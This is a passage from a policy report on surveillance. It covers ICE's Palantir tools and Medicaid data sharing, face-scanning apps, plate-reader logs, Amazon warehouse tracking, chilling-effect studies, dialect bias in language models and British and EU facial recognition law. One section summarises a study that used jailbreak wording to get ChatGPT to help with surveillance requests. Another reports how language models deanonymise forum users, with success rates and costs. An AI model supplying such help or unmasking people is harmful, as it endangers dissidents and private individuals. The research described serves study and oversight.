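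ICE avoided competitive bidding by citing urgency and Palantir's unique ability to deliver. In the legal analysis *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) accept that this may have been lawful, since Palantir knows ICE's systems and new software has to work with them. They object that if ICE needs Palantir only because it bought from Palantir before, each contract becomes a reason to award it the next. In October 2026 ICE cancelled another competition, worth $5 million to $10 million, and moved its visa-vetting system onto Palantir's Foundry. In *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, Tang (2026) notes that the official justification gave no price, schedule or reason for the choice.

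This is good evidence that Palantir profits and that ICE would find it hard to stop using Palantir, but not that ICE depends on Palantir for everything. Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*, reports that ICE uses another product, MuleSoft, to link data from its investigators, its deportation officers and other agencies. The claim that ICE depends on Palantir would look wrong if Palantir lost a competition and ICE switched suppliers without much trouble.

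In reply to the broader complaint, the government says it has the authority to do this. The renewal notice says ImmigrationOS supports presidential executive orders on immigration and cross-border crime. That identifies who authorised the system, but an authorised system can still leave people less able to contest what officials do to them.

### Medicaid records on a deportation map

ELITE, another Palantir tool, shows officers a map of people they might deport. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* reports that the tool opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their address, using data from the health department and other agencies. Some of the addresses come from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, whose members supplied them to get medical care.

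More than 20 states sued over the sharing of Medicaid data. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed health officials to give ICE certain details, such as home addresses, about immigrants in those states who lacked lawful status. In January the officials sent ICE much more, including a file on millions of people, some of them in the country legally. ICE then gave that file to Palantir, according to court filings described in Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).

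ICE was supposed to delete the file. Health officials later sent it again by mistake. ICE deleted the second copy, searched more widely, and discovered that half a dozen users still had the first. An ICE official told the court that he knew of no other copies, but that technical difficulties made it hard to promise the search had found every version. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data.

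So for about six months ICE could not reliably say who held the medical-insurance records of millions of people. The filings don't establish that officers arrested anyone because of the wrongly shared file, and the ICE official said nobody had used the second copy for law enforcement. The court also had some power over ICE, since Chhabria paused the sharing in late May. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he ordered the two sides to agree on the scope of his limits, partly because he was unsure how the limits applied to immigrants protected under a programme for people who arrived as children.

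### Who can open ELITE

*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that every deportation officer's phone comes with ELITE, a Palantir app. ICE had recently hired more than 12,000 people, and some were using the app before they had passed background checks. The government never published a privacy assessment of ELITE, although Loftus says the law requires one. The interviews are good evidence that access was widespread, but showing how often anyone misused it would require search logs that ICE hasn't released.

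The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE as a modest tool. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, its official list of AI systems, gives ELITE a start date of 7 June 2025 and says that its outputs "are limited to normalized address data". According to the entry, officers check these addresses before acting, so ELITE is not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects. DHS therefore decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a label that brings stricter rules. FedScoop counted 51 active DHS uses of AI with that label and another 46 that DHS had first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

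ICE agents have described ELITE differently. The ACLU cites their court testimony that the app showed how many people with an "immigration nexus" were in a particular place. ICE reportedly uses these numbers to find "target rich" areas.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The inventory covers AI, and the AI in ELITE consists of commercial language models that extract addresses from arrest records and warrants. Counting people on a map needs only an ordinary database. If both are accurate, the stricter rules did not apply to ELITE because its AI component is small, even though the tool as a whole helps officers decide which streets to visit. Rules that apply only to AI will miss much of the power that comes from combining records.

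Even the address score could matter a great deal. If a score of 80% were perfectly accurate, officers who visited 100 addresses with that score would go to the wrong home about 20 times. Nobody outside the government knows how accurate the scores are. DHS could support its position by releasing a sample of cases in which officers confirmed the address from another source before each visit. It could also argue that better addresses mean fewer raids on the wrong home, and outside researchers could use the same records to test that claim.

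### A face scan that people can't decline

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. It compares faces with photographs of travellers entering the United States and with another government database, and its fingerprint searches cover more than 320 million identities, according to Reason. The DHS inventory dates the app to 20 May 2025 and classifies it as high-impact. It lists testing, the impact assessment, independent review and an appeal process as "in-progress", although officers were already using the app.

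Responsibility for errors is also divided. ICE officers take the photograph, but Customs and Border Protection (CBP), a sister agency, owns and runs the matching software. CBP buys it from NEC, which also supplies London's police. ICE did not test the software. A person the software misidentified would have to work out which agency to complain to.

According to a factsheet from the campaign group Just Futures Law (2026), the app has been used more than 100,000 times, and DHS says that ICE doesn't let people decline a scan. Illinois sued DHS in January 2026, and the case is ongoing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. The state alleges that DHS keeps the app's biometric data for 15 years, even for US citizens, Biometric Update reports. London's live cameras, by contrast, delete unmatched faces at once.

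The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, filed another complaint in July. EPIC (2026) objects to the use of facial recognition on protesters and people observing ICE's work. It also says the government rescinded two policies that had limited such surveillance, a 2023 directive on facial recognition and a 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps. Withdrawing a written safeguard is stronger evidence of a shift in power than the existence of an app, because it means officials removed a limit they had previously accepted.

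The number of people who can run these scans is growing. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported a plan to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face, and *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) found that some local police already had one. The programme that deputises local officers for immigration work grew from 522 agencies in September 2025 to 2,067 on 1 December 2026 (Ramm, 2026, *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies*), though not all of those agencies necessarily have the app. Some agencies can't easily refuse to cooperate, because Texas now requires sheriffs who run jails to sign an agreement with ICE and lets the state's attorney general sue those who don't.

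Showing what the new systems changed is much harder. ICE added thousands of officers while it was introducing the systems, so a rise in arrests could come from the added staff, the software or new orders. *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations* (Kimery, 2026) reports that ICE also plans to spend more than $100 million on a network of analysts who will handle identity queries. Adding these analysts will make the software's effect even harder to isolate.

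An older ICE programme allowed a better test. From 2008, Secure Communities checked the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested against immigration records, and it reached different counties at different times. Thomas Miles and Adam Cox used those differences in *Does Immigration Enforcement Reduce Crime?* (2014) and found no observable effect on crime rates. This counts against officials' claim that joining the records would reduce crime, but not against other benefits they claimed, such as enforcing immigration law. A similar study of ELITE would need the date each field office began using it. 404 Media reports that lawyers have sued for contracts, training material and data-sharing agreements, which might help with such a study.

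### What number-plate logs reveal

Automated number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles and record where and when each plate appeared. Flock, an American company, sells them to police, businesses and homeowners' associations, and many customers let distant police forces search their cameras' records. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that Flock has cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Drivers can't opt out because the law requires them to display a plate.

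Officers have to enter a reason for each search, and journalists have obtained many of the search logs through public-records requests. In May 2025 Joseph Cox and Jason Koebler of 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. The log was not enough to test that explanation, but case documents released later showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the abortion and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

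The same month, 404 Media found more than 4,000 searches local and state police had run for federal agencies or possibly for immigration purposes. Sania and colleagues point out that informal favours like these help federal agencies get around state laws on plate data. Flock later acknowledged also running pilot programmes with federal immigration agencies, which it paused in August 2025.

The largest analysis came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It examined 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025, and found hundreds connected with protests. Openly recorded protest searches were therefore rare, at less than one in 10,000. The true number could be much higher, because an officer can enter only "investigation" as the reason for a search. Sania and colleagues argue that such vague entries make audits of Flock searches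 ineffective.

Flock's defenders say that plates are visible to everyone on the road, that the cameras help police find stolen cars and missing people, and that the logs make misuse detectable. The logs did expose the Texas search. To learn how common misuse is, an auditor could pick searches at random and compare each with its case file. If 300 searches all matched genuine criminal investigations, the rate of misuse would probably be below 1%. That would be good evidence against the claim that police routinely use the network for other purposes, though a 1% rate would mean 120,000 improper searches out of 12 million.

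Immigration Analytics' *ICE License Plate Readers* (2026) describes an investigation, published on 23 November, which found that ICE officers were scanning license plates at random despite DHS privacy limits. At the time, ICE was moving to extend its own contract for nationwide plate data.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Employers use surveillance to set the pace of work and decide who keeps a job. Amazon's warehouse system is unusually well documented because the company's lawyer described it to the US labour board during a dispute over a dismissal in Baltimore. The Verge published the documents in 2019. Scanners recorded the items each worker handled, and the system tracked each worker's rate and "time off task". It generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. Over about 13 months, the warehouse dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for this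 reason.

Amazon said that supervisors could override the system, but how often they did so matters more. If they cancelled a third of the automatic warnings, people were still making many of the decisions, but if they cancelled one in 500, the software was effectively making the decisions. The number of dismissals doesn't show whether people or software made them, and warehouses also dismissed slow workers before they had scanners.

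France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, found that scanners in Amazon's French warehouses recorded an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. They also recorded pauses of one to ten minutes and pauses longer than ten minutes. These measurements give managers a detailed record of a worker's day, and the worker has no equivalent record, so Amazon has most of the evidence in a dispute over a slow shift. The CNIL fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023, and Amazon appealed.

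In December 2024 a US Senate committee's majority staff reported that an internal Amazon study had linked working speed to injuries. Amazon said the study was flawed. An independent comparison of similar warehouses, some of which stopped disciplining workers for slow rates, could show how much the system affects injuries and dismissals.

### Does being watched change lawful behaviour?

The High Court in London gave little weight to Silkie Carlo's evidence that police cameras discourage protest. The best evidence of this kind of chilling effect comes from Secure Communities. In *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang compared counties as the fingerprint checks reached them. Hispanic citizens became less likely to claim food assistance and to sign up for subsidised health insurance, even though they were entitled to both and the government can't deport citizens. The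 decline was largest in households that mixed citizens and non-citizens, and smaller in "sanctuary" cities, which limit cooperation with ICE.

That pattern fits fear of exposing relatives better than a general loss of interest in benefits. But Secure Communities led to many deportations, so the study can't separate the effect of being checked from the effect of seeing neighbours removed. The study is relevant to the Medicaid case because people who think ICE can see their address may stop enrolling. Researchers could test this by comparing enrolment among eligible citizens in immigrant families before and after news of the data sharing, with citizens in other families as a control group.

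Evidence about surveillance without arrests is weaker. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all lawful to read, fell by about 20% to 30% after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. Some of the fall may have been due to fading interest in terrorism after the Boston Marathon bombing two months before the revelations. Penney found no comparable fall for other groups of articles, which makes it more likely that surveillance deterred readers but does not rule out fading interest.

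Surveillance by a government that punishes what it learns can affect people for decades. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied informers for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. They compared neighbouring areas on either side of internal borders, where the density of informers differed. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched areas trusted others and institutions less. A Stasi file could end someone's career, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a camera that deletes unmatched faces. The most useful study of such cameras would compare turnout at similar protests with and without announced facial recognition. If turnout didn't differ, Carlo's claim about them would be much harder to defend.

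### Two broad theories of AI and power

Some researchers make much larger claims than any of these studies can support. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that AI is fundamentally about concentrating power in large technology companies. Building the biggest models takes data, computing power and money that only a few firms have, and those firms then shape research and make other businesses depend on them. The institute says AI is mostly "used on us, not by us", with employers and governments using the resulting systems on people who can't opt out or contest the results.

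The last part of the argument describes Mobile Fortify well, but the part about large technology companies is less applicable to ICE. Palantir isn't among the firms that AI Now lists as the industry's key players, and ELITE uses language models only to extract addresses. Most of ICE's advantage comes from government records and the legal power to arrest people. ICE would have both without the latest AI, though software makes them easier to use on a large scale.

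AI Now also says that AI is "consistently" deployed in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse. One good counterexample would refute that, and the Pittsburgh trial, in which forecast-led patrols coincided with less violent crime and very few arrests, looks like one. Other parts of its argument are harder to refute, because AI Now says its warning holds whether or not the technology works and describes the companies' power as both growing and "vastly inflated". It called the industry a bubble and cited Anthropic's valuation of $61.5 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. Someone who accepts AI Now's argument could treat that increase as proof of concentrated power or as a bigger bubble. A narrower claim, such as that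 people overturn fewer wrong decisions when software is involved than when officials act alone, is more useful because evidence could show it to be false.

Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including Flock's cameras, Britain's live facial recognition vans, Amsterdam's Smart Check and the Xinjiang police platform, at ten stages from the original idea to current use. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, such as linking administrative records to policing, and safeguards that exist mainly on paper. They had expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both.

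Their clearest example of a changed purpose is Sfera, a face-recognition system that Moscow introduced for paying metro fares. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests, and many past protesters reported being arrested ahead of large holidays, when they had no protest planned. As an example of safeguards on paper, they cite reports that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target suggested by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli military says its analysts verify targets against international law.

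The study can show that the same features occur under different governments, but not how much they matter. Sania and colleagues chose systems already classed as surveillance, predictive policing or information control. They recorded only the features that enable authoritarian practices and left the features that restrain those practices for later work, so no system could have counted as evidence against the theory. They use Smart Check as an example of encoding protected characteristics, although Amsterdam tested it for bias, published the results and shut it down.

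A fairer test would examine restraints as carefully as dangers and include systems that courts, auditors or voters had stopped. If systems with similar features led to arrests of protesters only where courts were weak, the features would matter less than the institutions around them. Six cases are too few to establish that, but the Moscow and Amsterdam cases are consistent with it.

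## Testing language models as surveillance tools

The Stasi needed people to read letters, listen to calls and write up what informers told them, which limited how many lives it could follow closely. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to read and write, can do much of that work. It can summarise years of someone's posts, sort messages by topic or mood, and pick out two accounts that probably belong to the same person. Nazzaro's article about contract limits on military use of AI, *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, quotes the computer scientist David Bader as saying that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be "computationally impractical".

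### What it costs to read a million messages

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose an operator uses a model to label a million messages. Each message is 50 tokens long and is sent with 150 tokens of instructions, and each label is five tokens long. The model then reads 200 million tokens and writes five million. At an assumed $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the total is $225. At ten times those prices, it would be $2,250. A person who took ten seconds per message would need about 2,800 hours, which would cost about $56,000 at $20 an hour.

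This leaves out the cost of getting the messages and checking the results. Suppose that 100 of the million messages are what the operator wants, and that the model flags 90 of those and 1% of the rest. About 10,000 of its flags, or more than 99%, would be wrong. Paying someone to spend a minute on each flag would cost about $3,400, or 15 times as much as the model. An operator who skipped the checking would save most of the total cost but act on thousands of harmless messages.

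### Working out who wrote something

Language models can also infer things people never meant to reveal. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred from the comment that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

The researchers collected comments from 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours reading them and recording eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. When GPT-4 guessed these traits from the comments, its first guess agreed with 85.5% of the labels the researchers were reasonably sure of. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The models were about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human readers. After a commercial anonymisation tool blanked out the place names it detected, GPT-4's accuracy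 on location fell from 86% but was still 55%.

The researchers scored only 1,066 of the 4,160 possible labels (eight traits for each of 520 Reddit users). They weren't reasonably sure of a label for the rest, so the results don't measure how often GPT-4 would make a confident wrong guess about someone who had revealed little. The labels were also the researchers' own inferences, which the Reddit users never confirmed. The study is good evidence that a model can match a careful human reader at a much lower cost, but weaker evidence that its guesses are true.

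By 2026, researchers were using language models to identify people. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li identified six of 24 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues ran larger tests in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and tested whether language models could match the accounts to the profiles. They also split individual Reddit users' posts into two profiles and tried to match the halves.

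| Task | People tested | Correctly matched | Share of proposed matches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming Hacker News users by searching the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Finding a LinkedIn user among 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Matching a Reddit user's older and newer comments | 5,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Matching a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 3% | 99% |
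| Naming scientists from Anthropic's interviews | 33 | 27% | 82% |

In the LinkedIn task, an older method that compared lists of attributes found only 0.1% of people at the same precision (the share of proposed matches that were correct). The film result depended heavily on what people posted. At 90% precision, the models matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

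Identifying people by searching the web cost $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, a government could run the search on a million people for a few million dollars, and a stalker could run it on one person for a few dollars.

People who link an account to their real name probably take less care to hide than a dissident would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on real targets may therefore be lower, but argue that the false positive rate should carry over. That rate matters most when few of the targets can be found at all. Let π be the share of people who have a match in the records. Let T be the share of those people whom the software matches correctly, and M the share whom it matches to the wrong person. F is the false positive identification rate, which here means the share of people with no match for whom the software names somebody anyway. Then:

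precision = πT / [πT + πM + (1 − π)F]

If T is 50% and M and F are each 1% (invented values), precision is 98% when everyone has a match, 83% when one person in ten does, and 33% when one in 100 does.

Lermen and colleagues report that their method could find at least 9% of the people who had a match, at 90% precision, when only one person in 10,000 had one. By the formula, F would have to be about one in a million. They tested only about 5,000 people without a match, so this result must come from a setting that produced no false matches among them. With no errors in 5,000 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.06%. At that rate, a search for a million people would name nine correctly and about 600 wrongly. Anyone wrongly named could end up in the position of Angela Lipps, whom police jailed because she looked like someone else.

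### Asking ChatGPT for help

Someone who wants to build a surveillance system might also ask a chatbot how to do it. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) sent 110 requests to the free public version of ChatGPT in spring 2026. The requests covered seven areas, including camera networks, profiling individuals, monitoring software and disinformation. Half were plain, and half used "jailbreaks", wording designed to get around a model's safeguards.

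ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 73 of 110 overall. The difference is weak evidence that the jailbreaks worked, because the two sets asked for different things and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least often with requests for disinformation or censorship (8 of 18). Three answers contained both a refusal and code for a narrower version of the task.

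The percentages apply only to these requests, which Hussain revised after trying early versions on ChatGPT and did not intend to represent what ordinary users ask. One person coded every answer as helpful or not, although two other AI models that coded the same answers agreed between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. Some of the requests also have legitimate uses. For instance, an airport or a secret police force might want a system that recognises faces on hundreds of cameras.

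Nobody built anything from the answers or checked whether a web search would have been just as useful. Hussain accepts that much of the information is probably available elsewhere, but argues that a chatbot adds risk by collecting it in one place and adapting it to the user's situation. Researchers could test this by asking programmers of modest skill to build a system that tracks consenting volunteers through a building. Half the programmers would have a chatbot and half would have only a search engine. If both groups did equally well, it would matter much less that ChatGPT answered the questions.

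### What OpenAI has found its users doing

OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned are better evidence of what real users want, though most describe only attempts. One of them, *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for tools that monitored social media. The tools ran on other developers' models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*, the operators claimed to have used such a tool to send Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West. If that is true, the system worked, but the operators were selling a product and had a reason to exaggerate.

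In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning a user who had asked ChatGPT to draft a proposal for a system that would track Uyghurs' travel, compare it with police records and issue early warnings. The request doesn't show that anyone built the system. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* reports that people using other banned accounts had worked on a separate monitoring tool, and that OpenAI could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used it. In its study of China-linked abuse, OpenAI said the activity was consistent with use by individuals rather than large-scale adoption by institutions, and called its evidence a "limited snapshot".

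A case from February 2026 has more support from outside the chats. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports online activity that matched some of the tactics the user described and targeted dissidents and critics around the world. A real campaign therefore probably existed, but this evidence doesn't show that a language model chose or monitored the targets. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that related efforts continued with other tools.

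OpenAI can only monitor activity on its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama and run it privately, and a police force that did so would not appear in these reports. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much surveillance uses language models.

### Judging people by their dialect

Language models may also respond differently to the same message depending on its dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this with African American English, which has its own consistent grammar. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They then asked models about the person who had written each text. The prompts never mentioned race and the paired texts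 had the same meaning, so a consistent difference in the answers had to come from the dialect.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the most recent being GPT-4. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In trials where the defendant had committed murder, they imposed the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures also include unpaired tweets, which can differ in topic as well as dialect, but Hofmann and colleagues say the paired and unpaired results were consistent overall.

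Asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. A bias test that named a race would therefore have missed the problem.

Some newer models still show the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet on 12 traits, such as politeness and intelligence, and generally gave the standard English version better scores. Most of the differences were small to moderate when each tweet was rated alone. In side-by-side ratings, the average difference for DeepSeek-V3 grew by about half, though the increase was not consistent across other versions of Llama. Software that ranks people against each other may therefore be more biased than a test of single messages suggests.

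*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) covers a task closer to message screening. Six open-weight models labelled posts as positive, negative or neutral, and 13% to 48% of posts got a different label in standard English than in African American English. The researchers used another language model to translate the posts into standard English, so a mistranslation could also have changed the label. To reduce this problem, they translated each post back into African American English and counted only posts that then got their original label again.

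That precaution doesn't remove the effect of inconsistent labeling. If a model picked one of the three labels at random, then whenever two versions of a post happened to get the same label, the third would still differ two-thirds of the time. The two models with the highest rates often changed their labels even between two versions in African American English, so part of their 48% and 42% is probably due to inconsistency. Gemma-3 rarely did this, so its 13% is more convincing. The percentages also don't show which dialect got the more negative labels.

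*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open-weight models. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused prompts written in African American English. Their answers to the dialect prompts were also less sanitised and more negative. The researchers wrote these prompts with help from a language model instead of collecting them from native speakers, so the models may have been reacting partly to a caricature.

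These three 2026 studies tested models from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested whether models could recognise and produce the dialect, not how they judge its speakers. None of the studies measured how often a model flags harmless messages as threats. Researchers could measure this by having a model screen harmless messages paired across dialects and counting the false flags in each dialect.

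## Choosing between repair, legal limits and a ban

If a language model judges people by their dialect, the company that runs it could repair it by retraining. People who propose repairs see the harm as an error and assume that whoever runs the system will accept the fix. Those who propose legal limits see the harm as misuse, and the limits work only if someone outside the organisation using the system can see what it does and stop it. Those who support a ban see the capability itself as the harm. They usually believe that limited use won't stay limited, and that the benefits are worth giving up.

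Each remedy would have changed a different part of Shaun Thompson's encounter near London Bridge. Better software might not have confused him with his brother. A rule against demanding fingerprints from someone who has shown identity papers would have shortened the stop, and under a ban there would have been no camera.

### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the face search on the Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council show that the council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change in October 2024. According to Jones, Home Office ministers first heard about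 the bias that same month.

The share of searches that returned at least one possible match was 56% at the lower threshold and 14% at the higher one. With about 25,000 searches a month, the number giving officers a possible match would have fallen from 14,000 to 3,500. The documents describe "a once effective tactic" that now "returned results of limited benefit".

How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct, which can't be worked out from the council's percentages. Scottish figures allow a rough estimate. In the year before the change, 15 in every 1,000 Police Scotland searches of the database produced a positive match or lead. If that rate was typical, at least 405 of the 420 searches per 1,000 that stopped returning anything would not have produced a match or lead. But forces could also have lost most of the 15 useful results.

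The National Physical Laboratory's tests suggest a smaller loss. In searches for people who were in the gallery, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 made the software miss 16 more per 1,000. In searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, false matches fell from 99 per 1,000 to 12. The test photographs were clear, and blurred ones score lower, so real searches would lose more true matches. Nobody has published the two settings the police used. The police could measure the loss by rerunning searches at both thresholds for cases where they later identified the culprit by other means.

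Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". For this algorithm, that is partly true, because a low threshold helps officers find suspects from every group, but most of the extra false matches involve people from a few groups.

The public learned about the bias on 4 December 2025, when the Home Office published the laboratory's report. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests by then. That is weak reassurance, since a force that arrests the wrong person may not know why. Four leading police and crime commissioners and deputy mayors, who oversee forces locally, wrote that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design" (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation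 report*). They objected that officials had known about the failures for some time without telling the communities affected.

The Home Office had already bought the replacement algorithm from Idemia and planned to test it in early 2026. In November 2026 it said forces could start using the algorithm "from next year". That would be almost three years after the department saw the first draft findings, and at the usual rate police will have run roughly 800,000 searches in between. In the meantime the Home Office relied on officers to check each match, although inspectors later found that some investigators didn't know a match wasn't evidence.

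The police had two possible repairs. Changing the threshold was free and immediate, but it gave officers fewer results, and they reversed the change within weeks. The new algorithm, which the government paid for, is expected to make fewer errors without losing true matches. One case can't establish a rule, but this one fits the suspicion that operators accept a repair more readily when they don't lose anything they value.

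### What the new British law would change

Britain still has no law specifically about police facial recognition, but on 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and duties for the organisations that use the technology, and a new independent body to replace and extend existing oversight roles.

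EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the rules would form part of the Police Reform Bill. They would cover police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. The main proposals are:

- Police could use facial recognition only where it is proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers believe wanted people could be in the area.
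- Independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race.
- The new watchdog could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it.
- Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and shops and other businesses would get a separate code.

The "intelligence led" condition looks weak because wanted people could be at almost any busy London station on any day. The British Transport Police presumably believed this when they scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations and got no correct matches. A stricter condition would require evidence about a particular person or threat.

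The testing rule would not have prevented the threshold reversal. Independent scientists had already tested the algorithm and found the bias, and police chiefs knew about it when they lowered the threshold. To prevent it, the law would also have to set a limit on bias and require police to tell the watchdog when they change a setting.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, raised a similar concern in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plan and called the legislation urgent, but listed seven questions the plan leaves open, including how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. He also asked what Parliament will put in the law itself and what it will leave to the code, which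 matters because governments can usually change a code more easily than an Act. At live deployments, he had seen police forces work differently from one another, which national standards could fix.

Other respondents to the consultation wanted more. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), by the civil liberties group Liberty, supports a default ban on live use, with narrow exceptions that require independent authorisation. Gikay (2026), an academic submission, recommends a single place where affected people can complain and get redress. That would help someone like Thompson, who had to go to the High Court.

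The government says the consultation showed strong support for the technology. The consultation received 1,261 responses online and 588 by email, but the Home Office did not treat them as representative of the public. The department also surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults, which is a better basis for claims about public opinion.

Police and other agencies are acting before legislation is in place. McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that immigration officials have written their own rules for live deployments, including safeguards for watchlists and accuracy thresholds.

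### Laws in Europe, San Francisco and Illinois

Liberty favours the model of the European Union's AI Act, whose bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed serious crime. The list includes murder, rape and kidnapping but not shoplifting. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. A force can use an exception only if its country has passed a law allowing it.

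The Act also bans building face databases by copying pictures indiscriminately from the internet, which is how Clearview built its own. It treats retrospective searches more leniently, as a "high-risk" use with extra duties. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports a provisional EU agreement to postpone the high-risk rules. Even when the rules apply, police won't need a court's approval to first identify a suspect from evidence linked to the crime, which is the kind of search that led to Angela Lipps.

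San Francisco went further in 2019 and barred its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ordinance also covered face unlock on city employees' phones, so the city had to amend it later that year.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 instead gives people control over their data. A private company must explain in writing why it wants someone's face or fingerprint data and get written consent before collecting it. People can sue a company that violates their rights for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional, without proving any further injury.

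| Law | Who must obey it | What it forbids | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Police, for live recognition | Live recognition in public, outside the exceptions | Most retrospective searches |
| San Francisco ordinance | City departments | Any use of facial recognition | Private companies and federal agencies |
| Illinois privacy law | Private companies | Collecting biometric data without written consent | Police, and contractors working for them |
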